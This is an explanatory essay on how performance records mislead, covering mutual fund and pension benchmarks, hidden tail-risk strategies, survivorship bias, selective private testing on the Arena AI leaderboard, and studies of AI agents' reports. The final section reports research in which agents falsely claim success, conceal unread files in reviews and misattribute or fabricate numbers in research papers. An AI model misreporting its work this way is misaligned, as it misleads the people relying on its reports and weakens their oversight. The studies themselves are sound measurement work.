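Chen, Evans and Sun (2025) ask in the subtitle of *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent* whether funds are "cheating or competing". Their evidence is more favourable to the industry. Funds with mismatched indexes held 45% of the assets in their sample in 2008 and 27% in 2020, mostly because existing specialised funds switched to an index matching their style. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better-informed investors, pressure from institutions and competition between funds. The share of funds with mismatched indexes fell less, from 34.2% to 27.2%, according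 to figures the investment firm Alpha Architect quotes from the paper. Either large funds did most of the switching, or savers moved their money to funds whose indexes already fitted.

A fund can also have innocent reasons for naming an index that does not match its style. For years the regulator asked for a "broad-based" index, and its 1993 example used the S&P 500. A manager who copied that example for a fund of small companies with cheap shares was following the regulator's guidance. A fund that invests across several styles may have no index that fits it. Many savers would otherwise have bought an S&P 500 tracker. For them, comparing the fund with that index shows whether hiring the manager left them richer than the tracker would have, but not whether the manager picked shares well.

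Some economists would still hold managers to the index they named. Angelidis, Giamouridis and Tessaromatis, in *Revisiting mutual fund performance evaluation*, argue that excess performance should be measured against that index, because using a passive portfolio of equal risk gives different answers about a manager's stock picking and timing. This makes more sense when a client has written the index into the manager's instructions than when the manager's employer picked it.

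The direction of the errors can help separate the explanations. If funds chose carelessly or copied convention, some ill-fitting indexes would be too easy to beat and others too hard. Chen and colleagues find that pattern among broad funds, where a mismatched index does not bias measured performance. Specialised funds, however, tend to choose indexes that are easier to beat and carry less risk.

A consistent tilt toward easy indexes, even across a whole industry, can still come from habit, without any manager seeking them out. Bond funds rely heavily on one index, the Bloomberg U.S. Aggregate, which is less risky than most of the funds. *Credit Where It's Not Due*, a study of active bond funds, found that they beat their declared indexes by 3% over 36 months, entirely because of the choice of index. They underperformed better-fitting indexes.

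The timing of changes is harder to explain innocently. Bond funds seldom change their index, but they tend to do so after performing poorly, and to switch to an index that is easier to beat. Among share funds, an earlier draft by Mullally and Rossi found that in 59% of cases where a fund added an index, the index's style was not the closest match to the fund's strategy. Those indexes had returned 6.51 percentage points less over five years than the closest style had. A fund correcting an honest mistake would have no reason to choose an index with a worse record over the one that fits.

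The other 41% of additions did fit, which is consistent with the corrections Chen and colleagues describe. The two teams also seem to count different events, since Chen and colleagues record only 662 changes among 3,706 funds. Savers therefore have much more reason to suspect a fund that adopts a weaker index after bad years than one that has named the S&P 500 since it opened.

### A broad index for everyone

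In October 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US funds, narrowed funds' choice of required index. Under the SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports for Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds* (2022), that index must represent the whole of the relevant domestic or international share or bond market. According to the SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), indexes of growth, value or small-company shares do not qualify, and a healthcare fund can't use an index of healthcare companies to meet the rule. Funds had to comply in shareholder reports from July 24, 2024, but they may still show a narrower index alongside the broad one.

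The rule makes one comparison hard to manipulate, since indexes of the entire US share market differ little from one another, but these indexes may not match what a fund invests in. In *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right*, the fund industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), objects that a comparison with the whole market is often irrelevant for a fund that buys only energy or technology shares. In its 2025 survey, more than 90% of responding fund companies had adopted new broad indexes just to comply, for over 2,000 funds in total, and had kept their old indexes as well.

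ICI has an interest in looser rules, but the experiment by Eulenberg and Frey gives its objection some support. Participants invested more in a fund when it had beaten an irrelevant benchmark, and in a good year for technology, even badly run technology funds will beat the broad index.

Mullally and Rossi proposed a different remedy, letting funds compare past returns only with the indexes they named at the time. A fund could still change its strategy and its index, but the new index would apply only to returns from the date of the change. The SEC's guide to the 2022 rule lists no such requirement. Funds must always show a broad index, which limits the damage, but they can still change the narrower index beside it.

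### Benchmarks built from holdings or from rivals

Investors don't have to use an index that the fund supplies. Cremers and colleagues developed a method that can pick one based on the fund's portfolio, before the returns come in. In their 2019 draft, they tested whether this helps predict performance. Among funds whose portfolios differed greatly from their index, those with no discrepancy later earned an alpha of 1.28% a year, compared with 0.07% for those with one. The result needs confirmation from others, because Cremers is a director of an investment company and the idea that unusual portfolios predict good returns is contested.

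A benchmark built from a fund's holdings has a weakness too, because it changes whenever the manager changes the allocation. In the Brinson example, a benchmark matched to the fund would be 70% shares and 30% bonds. It would return 7.6%, and the fund would trail it by 0.4 points. The allocation effect would be zero because the weights match. That comparison fairly measures the manager's picks. But if the manager had moved into shares just before a crash, the benchmark would have moved too, so the comparison would not count that decision against the manager.

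The remaining option is to compare managers with one another, as fund companies often do when they set pay. *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (Evans, Gómez and colleagues, 2021) examines the pay disclosures of 1,043 US share funds from 2006 to 2012. The manager's bonus depended on performance against rival funds at 21% of the funds, against a market index at 29%, and against both at the other half. Many companies therefore judge their managers by a standard that differs from the one in the prospectus.

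Funds that paid managers by comparison with rivals did better, by 0.85% a year relative to the prospectus index and by 0.49% in four-factor alpha. The pay scheme may not have caused the difference, however, because the companies chose their own schemes and those that used rivals also had more sophisticated investors. Evans and colleagues also show in a model that comparison with rivals encourages risk-taking. If other managers are making the same bet, a manager who joins in loses little ground to them when it fails, but savers still lose money. The average return of rivals can also be lower than that of a cheap index fund, and it is overstated if failed funds have dropped out of it.

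### Pension funds that write their own benchmarks

Public pension funds hold private companies, property and other assets that have no daily price. Many report their performance against a "custom" benchmark with a component for each kind of asset. CFA Institute's *Institutional Portfolio Benchmarks* (2021), a blog article by the pension researcher Richard Ennis, compares these benchmarks with a passive alternative. Ennis used regression to find the mix of broad share and bond indexes that best tracked each fund's returns. For CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, the mix was 79% shares and 21% bonds.

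| Annual return | Fund | Custom benchmark | Passive mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalPERS, ten years to June 2020 | 8.54% | 8.51% | 9.68% |
| Average of the ten largest US public funds, ten years to June 2018 | 6.56% | 6.58% | 8.11% |

CalPERS matched its custom benchmark almost exactly and trailed the passive mix in all ten years. Ennis explains that the staff and consultants who devise the strategy also keep revising custom benchmarks to fit the portfolio. Some funds also pay staff bonuses for beating those benchmarks. The shortfall against the passive mix is close to the 1.1% of assets that Ennis estimates these funds spend on investing each year. Institutional Investor's *How Benchmarks Keep Pension Stakeholders in the Dark* describes a later study in which Ennis found that 24 funds trailed a passive strategy by 1.4% a year while reporting that they had beaten their own benchmarks by 0.3%.

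Ennis chose a baseline too, and a decade in which ordinary shares did very well. Munnell's *State and Local Pension Plans Have Gained Nothing from Complex Investing* reports a comparison by JP Aubry and Yimeng Yin that covers 2000 to 2023. Over that period, state and local pension funds and a simple portfolio of 60% US shares and 40% US bonds both returned about 6.1% a year. The pension funds were well ahead before the 2008 financial crisis and well behind after it, so accurate figures can support a critic if they start in 2010 or a defender if they end there.

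The benchmark matters even more for private equity, which means buying whole companies, usually with borrowed money. *How High is the Bar?* (Carlo, Eichholtz and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Ludovic Phalippou in which buyout funds beat the S&P 500 by 5.7% a year but trailed an index of small companies by 3.1% once that index included similar debt. Consultants help pension funds choose between such benchmarks. Institutional Investor's *Public Pensions Frequently Change Their Private Equity Benchmarks* describes a study of 210 US plans from 2001 to 2021, which found that a plan was 8% more likely to change its private equity benchmark in the two years after it changed its general consultant. The new benchmarks were often easier to beat, and consultants who changed them tended to win more contracts.

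Carlo and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in pension plans' property, infrastructure and commodity investments. They used records of 1,128 plans from 1991 to 2018 and found little evidence of it, although some of the benchmarks were easy to beat. Plans changed benchmarks most often in young markets where suitable indexes were only just appearing. Neither the chief investment officer's pay nor the make-up of the board reliably predicted the choice of benchmark.

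CalPERS has since adopted the kind of baseline Ennis recommended. On July 1, 2026, it replaced 11 asset-class benchmarks with a single reference portfolio of 75% global shares and 25% US Treasury bonds. Toth (2026), writing in *Reference Portfolio Benchmark Transition* for the consultancy that proposed the mix, points out that it is fully investable, unlike the old benchmark. The share index leaves out companies CalPERS has decided not to own, so the comparison will not show what those exclusions cost or earn.

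The old benchmark stays in the record for the years when it applied, as Mullally and Rossi wanted for mutual funds, so the ten-year comparison will not rest wholly on the new one until 2036. CalPERS (2026) announced a preliminary return of 14.8% for the year to June 2026 and compared it with the previous year's 11.6% and the 6.8% its board assumes for planning. Its publicly traded shares returned 24.1% that year and its bonds 5.9%, so a 75/25 mix of the two would have returned about 19.6%. One year is too short to judge a pension fund, and the values of its private assets were three months old, but the announcement did not compare the fund's return with that of such a mix.

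## Good records produced by hidden risk and missing failures

A fund's record can be misleading even when the fund reports its returns correctly and uses a suitable index. A rare loss may not have happened yet, or the managers who suffered one may have dropped out of the data.

### A bet that almost always pays

Suppose a manager with no skill runs a $100 million fund that tracks a share index, and wants to report 4% more than the index. The manager sells contracts that will cost the fund $104 million if some unlikely event, with a chance of 3.85%, happens during the year. A fair price for them is 3.85% of $104 million, or $4 million. The fund now holds $104 million, enough to keep the promise. If the event does not happen, the fund beats the index by 4%. If it does, the fund loses everything. (The index's own return would scale all these amounts without changing the comparison.)

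The chance of a good year is 1/1.04, or about 96%, and the chance of ten in a row is 1/1.04¹⁰, or about 68%. If 1,000 managers do this independently, about 676 will beat the index by 4% ten years running, and the other 324 will have lost all their clients' money. Clients of the 676 really do end up with 48% more than they would have had in the index. But if all the funds started at the same size, the clients as a whole have only what the index would have given them. Anyone who now hires one of the 676 for another ten years has a 32% chance of losing everything.

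Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove a general version of this. They wrote about hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and often keep their trading secret even from their own investors. Let xₜ be the fund's growth in year t divided by the benchmark's growth, so that 1.04 means beating it by 4%. A manager without skill can produce any chosen series of xs that never falls below 1, with a probability of at least

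1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

where T is the number of years. The manager doesn't need to know how anyone could earn such returns honestly.

Foster and Young invented a fund manager called Oz to show students how hidden risk can produce a good record. He starts with $100 million, keeps it in government bonds that pay 4%, and sells options that have a 10% chance of paying out each year. The fund earns 15.5% in a year without a payout, but if the options pay out, investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five years without a collapse, and his expected fees over that time exceed $19 million.

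Foster and Young doubt that real managers use anything so easy to spot. They describe a subtler scheme from the economist Andrew Lo, in which a fund sells insurance against sharp falls in the S&P 500, and they cite evidence that many hedge funds' returns resemble this scheme's. Some managers take this kind of risk because they wrongly believe they can outsmart the market, so the resemblance does not prove intent.

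### Why pay schemes fail to screen out the unskilled

Hedge funds commonly charge "two and twenty": 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. In an example from Foster and Young, a skilled manager's $100 million fund earns 10% a year above a safe return of 5% for ten years, and the manager collects over $80 million in fees. A mimic, an unskilled manager who uses options to copy that record, can expect more than $40 million in fees while adding no value. If fees can't be negative, the mimic's expected fee per dollar of expected returns is at least as high as the skilled manager's.

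The usual reforms do little to change this. A high-water mark, for example, withholds the bonus until the fund passes its previous peak. But a mimic who keeps the money in safe bonds has a fund that rises every year until it collapses, so the high-water mark never withholds the bonus before the collapse.

Even if the bonus is postponed until the end of year ten, a mimic faking 10% a year can expect about $17 million from it, as well as the yearly management fees. The mimic has only a 38.6% chance of lasting that long, but if it does, the fund will have grown to $352 million and the bonus will be $43 million. The faked growth increases the bonus at the same rate as the risk of collapse makes it less likely. Foster and Young's September 2008 draft gives the full $43 million as the expected bonus, but that leaves out the chance of collapse.

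Requiring managers to put their own money in the fund fails for a related reason. The option trades are fair bets, so the manager's stake loses nothing on average. A manager who dislikes the risk can also cancel it with opposite trades in a private account.

Any deposit that keeps out mimics who care only about average earnings also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose the manager must deposit $1, which the clients keep if the fund collapses. Over ten years, a skilled manager who beats the safe return by 10% a year could have turned that dollar into $2.59, measured against the safe return, and so wants at least $1.59 in fees for tying it up. The mimic has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the dollar, and so also breaks even at $1.59.

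A clawback also puts the manager's money at risk, by taking back bonuses from earlier years. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, find that even with postponed pay, clawbacks or outright penalties, mimics can capture a sizable share of the fees meant for skilled managers. They conclude that no pay scheme can separate mimics from skilled managers by past returns alone.

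Most people would not accept a 61% chance of ruining their fund and their reputation, but Foster and Young argue that a cautious mimic can start several funds under seemingly separate management, place an independent bet in each, and collect close to the average payoff. This works only if clients don't know who runs each fund. Secrecy matters to the whole argument, and *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* accepts that postponed bonuses and clawbacks might work if managers also disclosed their positions and strategies. A client who could read the fund's contracts might find the bet on the day the manager made it, while ten years of returns might never show it.

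### How long a record would have to be

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) shows how high returns must be before a principal who sees nothing else can rule out a hidden bet. A series of fair bets that starts with $1 is worth $1 on average at the end, however the manager arranges the bets. The chance of ending with $20 or more therefore can't exceed 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would be above $1. So a principal can reject luck and hidden bets at the 5% level that researchers usually require only if the fund has grown twenty-fold after subtracting the safe return and the effect of its market exposure. A fund that grows 4% a year after those subtractions needs 76 years to reach that level.

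Ordinary tests require much less because they assume that the results so far are typical of the strategy. Foster and colleagues describe an invented fund that gains about 0.33% a month, with some random variation to make the returns look natural, in exchange for a small monthly chance of losing everything. If the fund survives 25 years, the standard t-test would show an alpha of about 4% a year at a very high level of confidence. But 37% of funds that followed this strategy would last that long without any skill.

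Foster and colleagues also tested the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The probability that a run of fair bets would match its performance between November 1976 and December 2010 was at most 0.013, or about 0.001 in a more powerful version of the test. But they point out that they chose the company because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 shares, correcting for that choice raises the second figure to 0.475, which is no evidence of skill.

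The basic test protects clients but makes it very hard for honest managers to prove their skill. A manager who really adds 4% a year would retire long before passing it.

### A manipulation-proof measure and its limit

Managers can also game the measures that clients use to adjust returns for risk, including the alpha that Jensen introduced. Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, set out the conditions under which a measure can resist this. Their measure resembles the average satisfaction that a cautious investor would get from the fund's returns:

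Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{ (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + sₜ)]^(1 − ρ) }

Here rₜ and sₜ are the fund's return and the safe return in period t. T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years, and ρ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Θ is the constant yearly gain over the safe return that this investor would value as much as the fund's actual, varying returns.

Four features of the formula make it hard to game:

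- A higher return in any period always raises the score.
- Risk that brings no extra return lowers the score on average, because a loss costs more than an equal gain adds.
- Each period enters the sum separately, so a manager cannot improve the score by taking more or less risk according to how earlier periods went.
- The power form makes the score independent of the fund's size. With ρ set to suit the benchmark, a manager who knows nothing special can do no better on average than hold the benchmark.

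Suppose a fund beats the safe return by 4% in most years but has a 7.4% chance each year of losing half its value, which makes it a fair bet. With ρ set at 3, a long record that contains losses at their true rate scores −7.1% a year, and a ten-year record with a single loss scores −10.4%. But the fund has a 46% chance of going ten years without a loss, and then it scores +3.9%, the same as a fund that earns 4% above the safe return with no risk.

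"Manipulation-proof" thus means that an unskilled manager cannot raise the score on average across all possible outcomes, though the principal sees only the outcome that occurred. The claim is compatible with Foster and Young's result about pay because a disaster can lower a score without limit but can reduce a manager's fee only so far.

Rácz's *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* presents the "doubt ratio", which uses such a measure to detect manipulation. It estimates how much an investor would have to dislike risk to find a fund's record unattractive. If only an implausibly cautious investor would turn the fund down, its returns may be too smooth to be genuine. However, a strategy that really is safe and profitable would also look suspicious, and a manager can lower the ratio by adding some ordinary volatility to the returns.

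### Failures that leave the data

Someone who could see all 1,000 managers from the first example would not be fooled, because they would see the 324 collapses. But databases often drop funds that close, which causes survivorship bias. Backfill bias arises when a database adds a fund together with its earlier returns, because managers are more willing to join after good years than after bad ones. Incubation bias arises when a company starts several small funds in private and opens only the successful ones to the public, with their earlier records.

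Suppose 1,000 managers have no skill, and each has an independent 50% chance of beating the index in any year. Managers leave the business at the end of their first losing year. About 500 remain after one year, 125 after three and 31 after five. After ten years, about one remains, with a record of beating the index every year.

What a researcher would conclude after five years depends on which records go into the average.

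| Records in the average | Average yearly result against the index |
|---|---|
| The 31 managers still in business | +4.0 points |
| The 125 managers whom a database added after three winning years, with their full histories | +2.7 points |
| Every year that any of the 1,000 managers worked | 0 |
| Each of the 1,000 managers' own yearly average, counted equally | −1.5 points |

Only the third row is right. The last row includes every failure but is still wrong, because a manager who left after one bad year counts as much as one who worked for five. The researcher therefore has to weight the records properly as well as recover the missing ones.

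Missing failures can even make skill appear to persist from year to year. Suppose half the managers are cautious, with returns that have a standard deviation of 2 points, and half are bold, with a standard deviation of 10. In a winning year, the cautious managers gain 1.6 points on average and the bold ones gain 8.0. Among those who survive two years, the bold managers lead on average in both, so the first year's top performers appear to repeat their success in the second. Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross analysed this effect in *Survivorship bias in performance studies* (1992).

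Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha estimated in 2005 that ignoring liquidated hedge funds overstates hedge fund returns by about four percent. The best protection against this survivorship bias is to list the funds that existed on some past date and follow them all forward. Elton, Gruber and Blake did this for US mutual funds in a 1996 study, and traced investors' money through fund mergers. To correct for backfill, a researcher can discard all of a fund's returns from before it joined the database.

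Incubation bias is harder to correct because the failed funds may never have appeared on any list. In *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010), Richard Evans found that incubated funds outperformed other funds before opening to the public and lost that advantage afterwards. Judging a fund only by its returns since opening removes this bias.

### Private test runs on an AI leaderboard

AI developers can do something similar to incubation by testing several unreleased versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which studied Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, assuming that each model's chance of winning depends only on the gap between their scores. A 17-point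 lead, for example, means winning about 52% of the votes.

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

Researchers tested how much a developer could gain by submitting several models and publishing only the best score. They submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer who could discard the lower score would have moved up the rankings in both cases, even though the first two models were identical.

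LMArena, the company that ran the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the margins of error around the two identical copies' scores overlap, so a gap of that size is normal noise. That is true, but a developer who chooses the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. LMArena also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

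The two sides disagree widely about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their main text. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since more versions can only raise the expected best score. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen themselves. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

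A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on the noise. For evenly matched models, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, and the best-of-k formula gives an average inflation of about 14 points for the best of 50. With fewer votes, the inflation is larger. The two identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10.

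Score differences between versions of a model can reflect real voter preferences as well as noise. If a developer tests 27 versions and publishes the one voters truly prefer, its high score is partly earned. LMArena considers this a benefit and argues that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Singh and colleagues worry that developers will produce models that suit Arena's voters rather than better models. When they trained a model with more data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

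Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

LMArena first promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), on September 18, 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model that a developer had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has collected enough fresh votes. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keep the tag but still let developers test several versions in private, see the results and withdraw a version before its test is complete.

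Fresh votes deal well with the noise, because a version that was merely lucky in the first round is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the second. Someone choosing between released models may need nothing more. But anyone judging how reliably a developer produces good models would also need to see the versions it dropped. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to about three versions at a time. Arena's 2026 rules include neither proposal.

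Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters after their release, although it listed only 47 as retired. Removing old models is often reasonable, but when a model stops receiving votes, its score becomes less reliable as competitors and visitors' requests keep changing. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

### Lessons that an AI agent keeps

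Some AI agents store lessons from earlier tasks and discard those that work badly, which creates survivorship bias in their memory. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for agents that carry out tasks such as science experiments and online shopping in text-based simulations. When an attempt fails, a language model writes a rule that blocks the mistaken action in future. A monitor retires any rule whose usefulness falls below a threshold after four uses. Only 2 of the 23 rules for the science tasks reached four uses, so the monitor had no effect on the published results.

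Four uses would be a weak test in any case. Suppose an agent has 1,000 worthless lessons, each followed by success half the time by chance, and it keeps those that succeed in at least three of their first four uses. It will keep about 312, with an average success rate of 80% over those four uses, but they will still succeed only half the time on their next use. A principal who reads the memory should therefore judge each lesson only by what happened after the agent decided to keep it, just as Arena waits for fresh votes. Rare harm is even harder to see, since a rule that causes a serious mistake once in 100 uses has a 96% chance of causing none in its first four.

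*MetaAct* relies mainly on a different check, which replays each proposed rule against logs of past attempts before the agent uses it. Those logs need to contain successes as well as failures. In an early shopping experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the language model only failed attempts to learn from, and the rule it wrote blocked 61.4% of the successful ones.

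## AI agents' claims of success against independent checks

Few people dispute what a fund returned, so most of the errors described so far came from the comparison or from missing records. An AI agent's report can also be wrong about the outcome, as when the agent claims to have fixed a bug, reviewed a set of files or proved a theorem but has not. This is the first bracket in the formula for the error in a reported gain.

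### Checking a claim against the result

To measure false claims of success, researchers define success before the agent starts, for the same reason that a benchmark has to be set in advance. The agent does the task and reports what it achieved. A program or a person then checks the result without relying on that report, for example by reading the database the agent was supposed to update.

The same results can produce very different rates of false reporting, depending on the denominator. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and reports all 60 correctly, but claims success on 18 of its 40 failures and admits the other 22. Then 18% of all its reports, 45% of its reports on failed tasks, and 23% of its claims of success are false. A principal who has just read "done" needs the last of these rates, which depends on how hard the work is. If the agent had completed only 20 tasks and still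 misreported 45% of its failures, 64% of its claims of success would be false.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the final state of the environment in 11,755 runs. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures in some subject areas, but in only 3% in a telecoms area where the simulated customer also had to take actions. On AppWorld, coding agents that assessed their own work and gave an explicit status claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Because these rates vary so much, a principal cannot discount every agent's report by the same amount.

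### Reports of work left unfinished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models long but feasible reviews, such as checking the code of a billing service for security holes. They asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, then compared its answer with the log of what it had read. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in about 53% of the incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in about 27%.

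Each set of files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, 77%, but their principals knew the review was unfinished. Requiring agents to divide the work among subagents increased the number of files read. For every model, though, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete still did not disclose the gap.

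These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, and chose large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. They suggest that training may cause the false reports, but they did not test this. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent is rewarded as much for claiming a full review as for doing one, and may be rewarded less for admitting a gap.

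False reports are also common in everyday programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of 435 reports from agents to developers on real projects against the session records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). A typical report made about six checkable claims, and the error rates they published for an automatic detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

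Yang and colleagues classified 339 other claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though often the agent had made real progress. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check referred to an older version that was still running. A principal who looked only for passing tests would have accepted both reports. The collection leaves out errors that no user noticed, so subtler errors may be more common than it suggests.

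### Fabricated and misattributed numbers

A research paper contains many more claims than a coding report does. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists proposed the research directions from their own work and set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. The agents received all the conditions in advance, but none of the 135 papers met every one. Only 21 passed the integrity check, which includes whether the reported numbers match the agent's logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

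A paper fails the integrity check if it fails any one of its roughly 18 items. The papers failed about a fifth of all items, so most papers failed the check while passing most items.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to claims of work that the agent never did and to numbers that contradict its records. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, distinguish fabricated numbers, which no run produced, from misattributed ones, which are real but reported for the wrong run, metric or condition. They traced 211 reported results from a sample of the papers by hand and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files as the value of something else, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported results were misattributed.

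In one paper, an agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the figure came from the baseline run. Other agents reported a standard deviation as an average error, or a single run's result as the average of three runs.

The split between fabricated and misattributed numbers is uncertain, because the files contain so many numbers that a wrong one will often match something by accident. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry somewhere in the files. An invented number could therefore be counted as misattributed. One reported overhead of 1.57 matched only a line recording how many seconds a step took. The 0.9992 is better evidence of misattribution, because it is the same quantity from a closely related run. The six missing numbers may not be fabricated, since an agent could have calculated a value without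 saving it or quoted it from earlier research.

Fabricated and misattributed numbers both mislead readers, but they call for different checks. Searching an agent's files for a reported number can expose a fabricated one, but a misattributed number will usually be in the files and pass the check. In this sample, at least 87% of the unsupported numbers passed. An auditor has to establish which run produced each number, and even that does not reveal selective reporting, since the chosen numbers can all be accurate.

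### Where almost every report was right

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any false reports. Nine models each tried to prove 341 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Each agent could run its proof through Lean as it worked, and finished by reporting "solved" or "unsolved". The researchers then checked the proof in a fresh copy of the task that the agent could not alter. Of 2,969 reports, 2,959 were right and the other ten falsely claimed success. Another 100 runs ended without a report.

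The agents had many chances to misreport, because 1,369 of their attempts failed. Four of the models also took part in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, so each model's reports on two kinds of unfinished work can be compared.

| Model | False claims of success among failed proofs | Misleading reports among incomplete file reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 140 | 56 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 130 | 36 of 61 |
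| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 160 | 40 of 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 189 | 62 of 75 |

Fable 5 gave no final report in 98 of its 341 proof runs, so its zero is based on fewer reports than it appears from the table. Even so, a model's record on one kind of task is clearly a poor guide to its record on another.

Whether a machine can check success does not seem to explain which self-reports are reliable, because a machine can check a file review too. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage with a program that compared the files with the agent's log, and the agent had access to that information when it wrote its report.

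Agents that test their own work also miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks, each with an official test that decides success. The agents almost always tested their first complete solution with checks they had devised themselves. They caught 61% of the wrong solutions. When they found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time. These figures describe first solutions, many of which later improved, rather than final reports.

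An agent that can't run any tests does no better. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then read each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewing agent could not run the tests that could settle the question.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
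|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have replaced all three. The three models' estimates were too high on average and hardly distinguished good solutions from bad ones. The reviewer ranked a working solution above a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time. Lowering every estimate to correct the average would therefore not tell a principal which solutions to reject.

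The Lean proofs may differ because the agents could run almost the same check as the researchers before reporting. The form of the report may also matter, since an agent that must choose between "solved" and "unsolved" can't leave a gap unmentioned, as it can in a page of prose. When Arnal and colleagues took the Lean checker away from two models on 72 of the theorems, the number they could prove fell from about 40 to fewer than five. Comparing the models' reports with and without the checker would directly test whether access to it explains the difference.

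### A small pilot that made success visible

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, July 2026) describes a pilot that varied whether success was visible. An agent repeatedly edited a web page to improve it. In the hidden version, success meant more sign-ups from simulated users, whose behaviour the agent could not see. In the visible version, it meant meeting five written requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text, which anyone could check by reading the page.

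The pilot used one agent model and ran each arrangement three times, with six edits per run, so each arrangement covers only 18 edits. The table shows the share of accepted edits that brought no improvement.

| Who accepted the edits | Success hidden | Success visible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 50% |
| A separate, stronger model | 44% | 0% |

Making success visible eliminated the separate judge's errors but barely changed the agent's. The agent kept polishing the page after it had met all five requirements, and accepted every one of its own edits. This is evidence against the simple version of the explanation, that a checkable task is enough to make a self-report reliable.

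But the evidence is thin. The judge's 44% is four of the nine edits it accepted. In an earlier version of the pilot, which cut off part of the judge's input, its error rate on the visible task was 17%. The two tasks also differed in other ways. The bad edits in the hidden version mostly reduced sign-ups, while those in the visible version made no difference to the score. Park and Choi call the work exploratory and leave tests of other models and tasks for later.

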